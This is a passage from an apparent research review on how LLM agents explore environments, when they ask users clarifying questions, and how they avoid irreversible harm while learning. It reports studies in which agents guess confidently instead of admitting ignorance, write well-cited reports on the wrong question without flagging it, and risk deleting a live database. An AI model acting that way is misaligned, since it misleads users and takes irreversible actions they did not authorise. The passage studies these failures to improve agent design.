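Exploring one WebArena site used about 7 million tokens. This is worthwhile if the agent will do hundreds of tasks there, but hard to justify for a single request such as deleting an old database.

### Completing tasks without knowing the environment

An agent can complete a task and still know little about its environment. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests task completion and knowledge of the environment separately, using a method called Task2Quiz. An agent first attempts a series of tasks in a text game, chosen so that together they would take it to every room and object it can reach. It then answers questions about the game from memory, such as where an object is, how two rooms connect, which key fits a lock, or whether a box is locked. The test has 30 games, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

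Task success is a poor guide to what an agent has learned about its surroundings. GPT-5.1 completed 69 per cent of the tasks and answered 50 per cent of the quiz questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34 per cent of the tasks but answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly. GLM-4.6 completed fewer tasks as the games got bigger, but its quiz score stayed fairly steady.

The quiz scores are hard to compare between agents, though, because a question counts as unanswerable for any agent that never came across the evidence for its answer. An agent that got stuck early could score well by admitting what it didn't know, which may explain part of Qwen3-32B's result.

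Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is too little exploring, because agents did worst on properties they could discover only by trying something, such as whether a box is locked. The agents answered 27 to 47 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 55 to 68 per cent of questions about where things are. But the scoring already allows for evidence that an agent never saw, so the wrong answers must come at least partly from other problems, such as forgetting what happened or guessing instead of admitting ignorance. The agents also had tasks to do, so the test doesn't show how much they would have explored without any tasks.

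The study also gives a reason to doubt the written summary in explore-then-act. Agents that kept their full history completed more tasks than agents whose memory systems stored selected or condensed information. GLM-4.6 completed 61 per cent of tasks with its full history and between 39 and 51 per cent with three such systems. The researchers suspect that condensing the history loses details. A summary written before the agent knows its task could lose details too, because the agent can't yet tell which ones will matter.

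### From slot machines to experiments

The earliest tests of exploration in language models used bandit problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked whether large language models can explore "in-context", meaning from the text in their prompt without further training. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one of the 32 prompt designs in the 2024 study produced reliable exploration. That design, used with GPT-4, told the model to reason step by step and gave it a ready-made summary of past results.

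Gurjar and colleagues repeated one of the bandit problems with a small model, Llama-3.1 8B. One of the five options paid out 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. Each run lasted 500 rounds. With the sampling temperature at 0, the model never chose the best option in the second half of the run in 90 per cent of runs. A standard UCB algorithm did the same in about 1 per cent.

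Adding randomness is an unreliable way to make a model explore more. In a bandit problem, raising the temperature to 1.5 cut the model's regret from 90 to 35, compared with 18 for UCB. But in TextWorld, a set of text games, the same temperature reduced its score from 39 per cent to zero. Any valid choice in a bandit problem brings information, while an agent in a text game has to produce a sensible command, and high temperatures often produce nonsense. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) finds that extra randomness mainly changes how a model's behaviour looks, without improving its exploration.

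Newer models can handle simple bandits, but the names of the options can mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three mid-sized models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the version without noise, an agent could learn all three rewards by trying each option once. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as a UCB algorithm. When the researchers instead named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose from 0.16 to 0.79 and Gemini's rose from 0.15 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

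This is a very simple case of premature exploitation. The models treat a name as evidence, and once the option with the good name gives an acceptable reward, they don't try the others. A coding agent could make the same mistake by assuming from its name that a live database called "old_backup" isn't in use. The models explored much more when all the rewards were negative, probably because a negative number looks like a bad result even when it is the best available.

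Agents also commit too early when choosing which other agents to work with. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigned work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agent picked a favorite within the first few rounds, often the worse peer, and ended up sending it nearly all the work.

Testing how stronger models explore requires harder tasks, in which an agent must think of its own experiments. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models, including GPT-5.4, choose experiments from seven chemistry and biology datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning, but mostly chose experiments close to those already in their prompt. On two of three measures, a model that expressed more intention to explore did not explore more. When the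 researchers removed the history of past experiments, the models chose more varied ones. The researchers conclude that the models try to explore but do it poorly because they cannot move away from the examples in their prompt. An agent's statement that it is exploring is therefore weak evidence that it will learn anything new.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026) reported a similar problem with newer models. An agent had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins, and could use each measurement to try a new protein or re-test a promising one. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 per cent of their measurements for re-tests. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 per cent and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading.

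All five models chose a worse protein than a simple scripted rule did. The rule changed one letter of its best protein at a time and used 24 per cent of its measurements to re-test proteins. The models' choices had true values between 7.62 and 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the rule's choice and 8.76 for the best protein. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers tuned the rule after the runs and left the models' reasoning off or at a minimum. With data from one real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than the rule.

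The three models that re-tested most seem to have run out of new proteins to suggest. Most proteins in the simulation don't work, so the simulator rejected many of the new ones the models suggested. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried proteins, they re-tested less, and on one set of real data two of them found much better proteins. Giving them an organized summary of past readings made almost no difference. If an agent explores too little, its designer may therefore do better to suggest things it could test than to tell it to explore.

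Agents have achieved their best recent results on a task where they can easily devise tests. In *ExplorationBench*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading systems a small programming language and a manual for it in which 31 details were wrong or missing. For example, an undocumented rule altered every whole number, so a command to print 100 printed 127. Each system could run up to 48 test programs over four rounds and then had to solve 70 new problems without running anything. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 3.8 to 89.0 per cent in the best of its three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 11.0 to 88.1 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol discovered two of the most important rules with one well-designed program, and its score reached 81.9 per cent after the first round. Systems that got the same number of turns to think but couldn't run programs scored 11 per cent or less.

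These results show that strong models can explore well but don't always do so. Claude Opus 5's worst attempt ended at 49.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's three attempts ranged from 6.2 to 79.0 per cent. In six of the 30 attempts, the final score was at least three points below an earlier one, so more exploring had either not helped or made things worse.

*ExplorationBench* also concludes that systems learn more from experiments they choose themselves. When each system was given the test programs from its own best attempt and had to run them in order, the median score fell from 67.4 to 41.2 per cent. Luck could explain much of this drop, because the 67.4 per cent is the median of each system's best attempt out of three, while each system ran the replay only once. The median of the systems' average scores is about 43 per cent, close to the replay score. In a second world, built on logical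 proofs, the researchers found no advantage for self-chosen experiments.

### Can agents decide when to explore?

Nearly all these studies have the agent explore first and then act, or treat the whole task as a series of experiments. They show that agents often explore too little or badly, and that training and better procedures can help. They provide little evidence on whether an agent should return to exploring during a task, or what should trigger that return.

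Telling an agent to explore whenever it is unsure doesn't work well. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) tried this with twelve trained agents on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone. Eight did worse when told to try other actions in unfamiliar situations.

Hua and colleagues train the agent to judge when exploring is worthwhile. At every step, it writes down what it is trying to find out, updates its notes and takes an action. A separate model estimates how typical the agent's notes are of successful runs from the same situation. The agent's reward for exploring is the larger of two numbers. The first is the estimate for its existing notes. The second is the estimate after adding what it has just seen to those notes, multiplied by γ². The discount γ is slightly below 1, and it applies twice because the agent needs one step to look and another to use what it saw. If γ were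 0.95, a new observation would have to raise the estimate by more than about 11 per cent to increase the reward.

This is closer to the value of information than to an uncertainty threshold, since an observation counts only if it makes success more likely. The researchers report improvements of 20 to 60 per cent over existing methods in four kinds of environment. However, their agent also keeps structured notes and learns from a different reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better timing.

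Gurjar and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, using a method that requires no training. At every step, the model decides whether to take its preferred action or explore. To explore, it lists 20 possible actions, discards those it has already tried in the same situation, and picks one of the rest at random, favouring those it considers likely. For Llama-3.1 8B, letting the model decide when to explore worked much better in text games than a fixed schedule that gradually reduced exploration. The fixed schedule did well in the bandit problem, which fits the pattern in simpler agents that repeated switching helps most when uncertainty returns.

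Part of the benefit came from escaping loops. In TextWorld, agents using ordinary prompts repeated an action in the same situation more than 600 times across ten tasks and almost never escaped the loop within three steps. The new method reduced the repeats to 185, and the agent escaped in about a fifth of them. But exploring here means trying something different, which may not be the action that reveals the most. The model also relies only on its own judgement to decide when to explore, and the researchers suggest that a more explicit signal, such as detecting a loop, might work better.

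A clearer test would keep the agent, its way of exploring and its total number of steps the same, and vary only the timing of its exploration. One version would explore only at the start, another at regular intervals, and a third whenever an observation contradicted its notes. The altered versions of ALFWorld would suit this test if the objects moved halfway through a task. An agent that had explored only at the start would then have outdated notes, while one that noticed the contradiction could explore again. The same agents should also run in a house where nothing moves, to show how many steps the third version wastes on false alarms.

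## When should an agent ask its user a question?

An agent should ask when it needs something that only the user can supply and the answer is likely to help enough to justify the interruption. It can learn which of two databases is in use by exploring the server, but probably not whether the developer who typed "clean up" wanted to delete the old one or archive it. Some current agents ask in nearly every task, and others almost never do. When an agent does ask, a few specific questions often help as much as a long list.

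### A goal that only the user knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models this situation mathematically as an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what they want, but both know how likely each possibility was at the start.

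Suppose the developer wants one of two databases deleted, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the right one. The developer and the agent receive the same reward: 10 for deleting the right database, −1,000 for deleting the wrong one, and −1 for a question, because it takes up the developer's time. Without asking, the agent's best option is to leave both databases alone, for a reward of 0. If it asks and the developer answers correctly, it can delete the right one for a total of 9. The agent asks because the answer helps with the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, even without separate objectives for learning and teaching.

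An agent with a fixed goal has no such reason to ask. If its reward depended only on deleting the older database, the developer's answer couldn't change what it should do, so it wouldn't ask even if the developer wanted to keep that database.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of strategies for the person and the robot is the same kind of problem as the tiger game, with the person's wishes hidden instead of the tiger. They also prove that the person should sometimes act differently than they would alone. Accepting a lower reward for a while can be better if it shows the robot more clearly what the person wants.

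The model therefore assumes that users know what they want, that what they want doesn't change, and that they teach the robot as well as anyone could. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that to teach optimally, a person has to think about both the task and how the robot learns. That may be harder than simply doing the task well.

Users may not know what they want at first. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of requests that three junior researchers made to a deep research agent, which searches the web and scientific papers and writes a long report. When a report was unsatisfactory, the researchers reworded their request and tried again. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final request contained information that the first one lacked, such as a time period or a technical term. The logs don't show whether the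 researchers already had this information in mind or realised that it mattered only after seeing a poor report. An early question from the agent would have helped in the first case, but in the second they might not have been able to answer it.

### Weighing a question against the user's effort

In *Value of Information*, the agent decides when to ask using the rule from the section on checking, with a fixed penalty per question for the user's effort. The probabilities come from a language model, which estimates how likely the user is to want each thing, predicts the possible answers to each question, and estimates again after each answer. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

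The researchers tested this method in four settings with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 20 Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in the animal game. In the other two settings, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and buy products online from requests that the researchers had made less specific by removing details such as size and colour.

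They compared it with an agent that never asked, one that asked a fixed number of questions, one prompted to ask when it was unsure, and one that asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold. At each penalty, they searched over nine settings to find the best of these other methods. The table gives Gemini's scores on animals and diseases together.

| Penalty per question | Best other method | Its score | Score of the value-of-information method |
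|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never asking | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". That gain came at the middle penalty, and at the two highest penalties the method did worse than a simpler one. At a penalty of 0.20, it would have done better by never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities would not expect to lose by asking, because it asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. This agent probably overestimated the value of the answers. The paper's tests fit this explanation, since the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

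The method still has the practical advantage of having no threshold to set. The best confidence threshold changed with the penalty, so a developer using one would have to find a new value for each task. The paper reports that the method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested.

A fixed penalty is a crude measure of how much a question burdens the user. Two questions in one message take less effort to answer than two separate interruptions, and a tenth question may annoy someone who didn't mind the first. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of asking questions when an agent works alone on long tasks. The user has to interrupt other work, the agent's work stops until the answer arrives, and too many questions make the user trust the agent less.

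### What agents gain by asking

Pu and colleagues took long tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, such as the goal, a rule to follow or the location of a file. They ran agents several times on each altered task to see whether the missing information mattered. They then let the agents question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered questions only about them.

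The table shows results for two of the three groups of tasks. The coding tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, and the tool tasks come from MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing and using online tools. An agent succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded. The last column shows the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions the agent asked.

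| Tasks | Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success when it could not ask | Success when it could ask | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% | 0.08 |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| Coding | Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% | 0.06 |
| Coding | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% | 0 |
| Tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |

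On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about 290 questions in 300 attempts and Sonnet 4.5 asked about 33. Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain because it did better without help, but it still finished 12 points behind GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on these tasks, yet its average score for partial progress was seven points higher when it could ask, so small differences in these results are weak evidence that asking helped. Gemini 3 Pro's four-point gain could easily be chance, but GPT-5.2's 22-point gain is much harder to explain that way.

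On the tool tasks, both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points, but Sonnet 4.5 asked well under half as many questions. It asked in nearly three-quarters of its attempts on these tasks but rarely on coding tasks, possibly because a coding agent can read the existing program and may treat what it finds there as enough.

Gain per question is a poor guide to how much an agent should ask. An agent can score well by asking one obvious question and guessing everything else. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, on simulated office tasks, where its success rose by less than five points. Measuring what an agent's last few questions added would be more useful.

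In another of the study's experiments, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, told it that the user was waiting to answer, or said nothing about the user's time. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With no information about the user's time, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Roughly, the first 124 questions added 0.13 points each, the next 62 added 0.11, and the last 80 added only 0.03. These were separate runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that extra questions soon become much less useful. The experiment also shows that an agent can adjust how much it asks when told how busy the user is.

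The wording of a request also affects whether an agent notices missing information. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it. The vague phrase often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas a gap may be easier to recognise. The developer's "old database" is similarly vague.

### Which questions are worth asking

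Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing facts matter most to a coding agent. They sorted the information in each of 500 reports of real software problems into six categories, then rewrote the reports with one to three categories left out. On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent.

To estimate how much each category mattered, the researchers used Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among the factors that contributed to it. Error information, such as the exact error message, received 34 per cent of the credit. Details of how to make the repair received 18 per cent, software versions 16, steps for reproducing the problem 14, and the expected behaviour 11. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is only rough. But it makes sense that an error message would help a lot, because it often shows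 which part of the program failed.

The researchers also argue that the facts people leave out most often are not the ones that matter most. This is hard to judge because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, 65 per cent of incomplete reports lack the expected behaviour and 33 per cent lack error information. The table swaps these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most important one, and much of the mismatch between frequency and importance disappears.

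A question about an important fact is still useless if the user can't answer it. Most people who report a problem can copy an error message or look up their Python version, but few can explain the order in which a program's internal components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the answer was missing from the shortened report but present in the original. Answerable questions tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do. This definition is only an approximation, since a real user may know things they didn't write down, or may have forgotten things they did.

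As the agent received answers to more questions, its success levelled off and a smaller share of its questions were answerable. The most useful questions may run out early, after which further replies add text without useful information. Asking more can therefore be unhelpful even if the user doesn't mind answering.

The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to avoid generic questions and questions the report already answered, and to prefer questions that were important and answerable. The table shows how well a coding agent did on 250 incomplete reports when different models wrote the questions.

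| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Full report, no questions | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were about equally helpful, differing by only three reports, but CLARITI asked 41 per cent fewer questions. Of CLARITI's questions, 26 per cent were about errors, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. But only about 37 per cent of each model's questions were answerable.

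When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4 per cent, hardly better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent, but their figures don't clearly support this. The model trained without answerability asked answerable questions 34 per cent of the time, the same as GPT-5 nano, yet GPT-5 nano's questions raised success to 29.6 per cent. Something else must explain at least part of the fall.

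Models also differ in how quickly their questions get the needed detail. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding models on short programming problems with missing or vague instructions. GPT-5-Coder needed an average of 1.5 conversation turns to obtain a missing detail, and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. These averages leave out details that a model never obtained, so they don't measure how many of the missing details each model obtained.

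Agents also have to use the answers. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents vague requests for 480 complete programs and a simulated user to question. Asking questions closed only part of the performance gap between a vague request and a full specification. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not always pass more tests. The agents' main difficulty was keeping track of what the user had said and building all of it into a working program.

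### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training mostly rewards answers, so it gives a language model little reason to ask questions. Simply telling a model to ask also works poorly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters that had been told it could ask for clarification before answering questions about financial tables. The model asked for clarification on about 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones.

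CIGAsk, a training method, uses separate rewards for when to ask and what to ask. The first reward requires knowing which questions in the training data are ambiguous. If a question is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the question is clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking and gains nothing extra for answering directly.

The second reward measures how much the user's reply helps. Suppose a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is proportional to

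log *P*(correct answer with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer without it).

If the model asks which year the user means and the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the natural log of the probability rises by about 1.4, and the model gains 0.3 times that, or about 0.42. If it asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the question, it gains almost nothing.

Removing either reward shows its effect. The accuracy score here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1.

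| Training | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87% | 26% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Only the reward for what to ask | 17% | 4% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

The reward for when to ask has by far the larger effect on how often the model asks, and the other reward makes the replies more useful. But the fully trained model still asks too much. Only 16 per cent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, about six in ten of the model's requests for clarification would be about questions that were already clear. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't count the user's time.

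*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for agents that handle customer requests for shops and airlines. A small separate model watches the agent work and decides, after each action and its result, whether to ask the user a question. The model's reward is the increase in the probability it assigns to a written description of the user's true goal. The reward is zero if it asks nothing and negative if a question only adds confusion and lowers that probability.

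During training, the simulated user gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned the reward by asking something generic. Rewarding the increase in probability, and not just its final level, also mattered. One agent succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time without any questions, 12.8 per cent when only the final level was rewarded, and 17.8 per cent with the full method.

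Deng and colleagues tested the trained model with five different agents. It asked an average of 1.2 questions per task and, according to the paper, raised success by 3.7 percentage points. The results for the five agents average to a gain of 3.4 points, most of which comes from only 50 airline tasks. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success. When the researchers varied the number of questions the trained model could ask, success was highest at a moderate limit and levelled off or fell at higher limits.

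Neither method fully measures the value of a user's reply. Deng and colleagues' method rewards any reply that makes the user's goal more predictable, including details that would not change what the agent does. CIGAsk comes closer because it rewards only replies that make the correct answer more likely. But it treats all mistakes of the same size as equally serious, whether the user needs the figure for a quiz or a tax return.

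### Asking real people

In most of these experiments, a language model or a script plays the user. It has the missing information, answers every sensible question immediately, and never gets tired. Real users may be away, misunderstand the question, or confidently give a wrong answer, so the same questions would probably help less in practice than in these experiments. But real users can also watch the agent and correct it before it asks, which most simulated users don't do.

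Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some of the best evidence from real use, drawn from about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did. The company takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

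The study also lists why Claude Code stopped working and why users interrupted it, based on samples of 500,000 of each.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
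| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 per cent of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, the situation most of the experiments imitate. The agent much more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which can help a user who may have no preference until they see the options.

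Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked a question, but in others the user may have noticed a mistake that no question would have prevented. Another 5 per cent of interruptions changed the requirements, so real users' goals do not always stay fixed as they do in an assistance game.

These figures cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups. Some of the product's features, such as a mode for planning before starting, may encourage questions. The study doesn't compare what happened after the agent asked with what would have happened if it had continued without asking, so it can't show whether the questions were worth the interruption.

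The timing of a question can affect how soon the user sees it. Half of Claude Code's periods of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the screen when the agent stopped. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who leaves an agent to work for that long may not see a question until much later.

### Asking, looking or making an assumption

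An agent that lacks information can also search its environment for it, or state an assumption and continue. Wen and colleagues examined what deep research agents do when a request is incomplete. They altered requests from three existing tests by removing limits such as time and place, replacing technical terms with vague ones, and deleting preferences about the answer. The table gives the range across the three tests when the researchers made all the changes that applied.

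| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The agents' report scores fell by 26 to 65 per cent. But the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user could easily mistake a report on the wrong question for a good one. One request was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil removal. When the researchers left the operation out of the request, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

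In three of the four kinds of incomplete request, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing a problem. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, in which case the report would probably have been poor anyway. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an agent the same incomplete requests several times and varying whether they tell it to ask the user, state an assumption, or do neither.

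An assumption is most useful if the user can correct it before it wastes much work. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure which format a user wants for a report, and a wrong guess would waste 45 minutes. Guessing would then waste nine minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the user is present and can answer in a minute. If the user is away for half an hour, the agent saves time by stating its assumption at the top of the work and continuing, or by starting on a part that doesn't depend on the answer. This reasoning applies only to mistakes that the agent can undo, so an agent that isn't sure which database to delete should wait for the user's answer.

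An agent can sometimes avoid asking the user a question by looking for the answer first. This takes none of the user's time, and what the agent finds may be more accurate than the user's memory. Wen and colleagues argue that agents need to learn which gaps they can fill by searching and which only the user can fill. In their tests, more searching did not make up for missing instructions. With the most incomplete requests, all three agents found more new documents, but they changed topic more often and went into less depth.

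The database is a harder case because the agent needs information from both the developer and a read-only check. The developer knows which database they have in mind, but may be wrong about whether anything still uses it. If their answer identifies the right database 95 per cent of the time, the agent is as sure as it was about the probably stale database in the earlier example. With the same amounts at stake, that answer alone doesn't justify deleting anything, and neither does a read-only check alone if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

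If the developer's mistakes and the check's errors are independent, the agent can delete the database when the developer's answer and the check agree. Asking and checking together then gain about 1.55 on average, after subtracting 1 for each, although neither is worth anything alone. If they disagree, the agent should delete neither database. It can tell the developer what it found, for example that the database they named received new data that morning, and ask again.

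## How can an agent explore without doing harm?

An agent can explore safely if the actions it uses to gather information can't do lasting damage, or if someone it trusts chooses the risky ones. Most learning algorithms have neither protection. They learn by trying every option, which is fine for testing website layouts but not for an agent that could delete the only copy of a company's records.

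### Why trial and error fails

Learning theorists usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. In a bandit problem, one bad choice can lose only a limited amount of reward, so later good choices can make up for it. In reinforcement learning, theorists often assume that the environment restarts after each attempt, or that the agent can always get back to where it was.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens without such assumptions. An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that would tell it which is which, so it has to guess.

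Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that explore thoroughly. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position with probability 1. This is a modest standard, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as possible from inside the trap.

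The theorem requires one assumption about the agent's actual environment, the "No Heaven Assumption". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action may have a value that approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward from then on. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible.

An event stays accessible if some recognisable kind of situation recurs forever and a fixed plan carried out from that situation would cause the event with at least some fixed probability above zero. The researchers call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing many other abilities too. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

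The proof depends on the fact that the agent can never rule out that a dangerous plan will succeed on the next attempt. Suppose it has tried the plan nine times and gained nothing. In some computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, the tenth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at nine attempts, or at any other number. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004 per cent.

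An agent can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5, and another pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50 per cent belief that the second action will never pay and a 25 per cent belief that it pays from the start. A reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent explores. After a failed attempt at step 100, it thinks the chance of any future payoff is about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops for good. It may be missing a better action, but it no longer has to try everything. The theorem also gives no bound on when disaster comes, which could be long after any real agent has finished its work.

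### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. However, Mentee weighs every computable model of its environment, which no real computer could do exactly.

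*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids that calculation. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. If every action is 99.9 per cent safe, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

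Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as runs get longer.

In general this is impossible. Suppose that situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section. The mentor always takes the safe action, but which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

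Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed under two conditions. One is *local generalisation*, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there, then for some fixed *L*,

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′).

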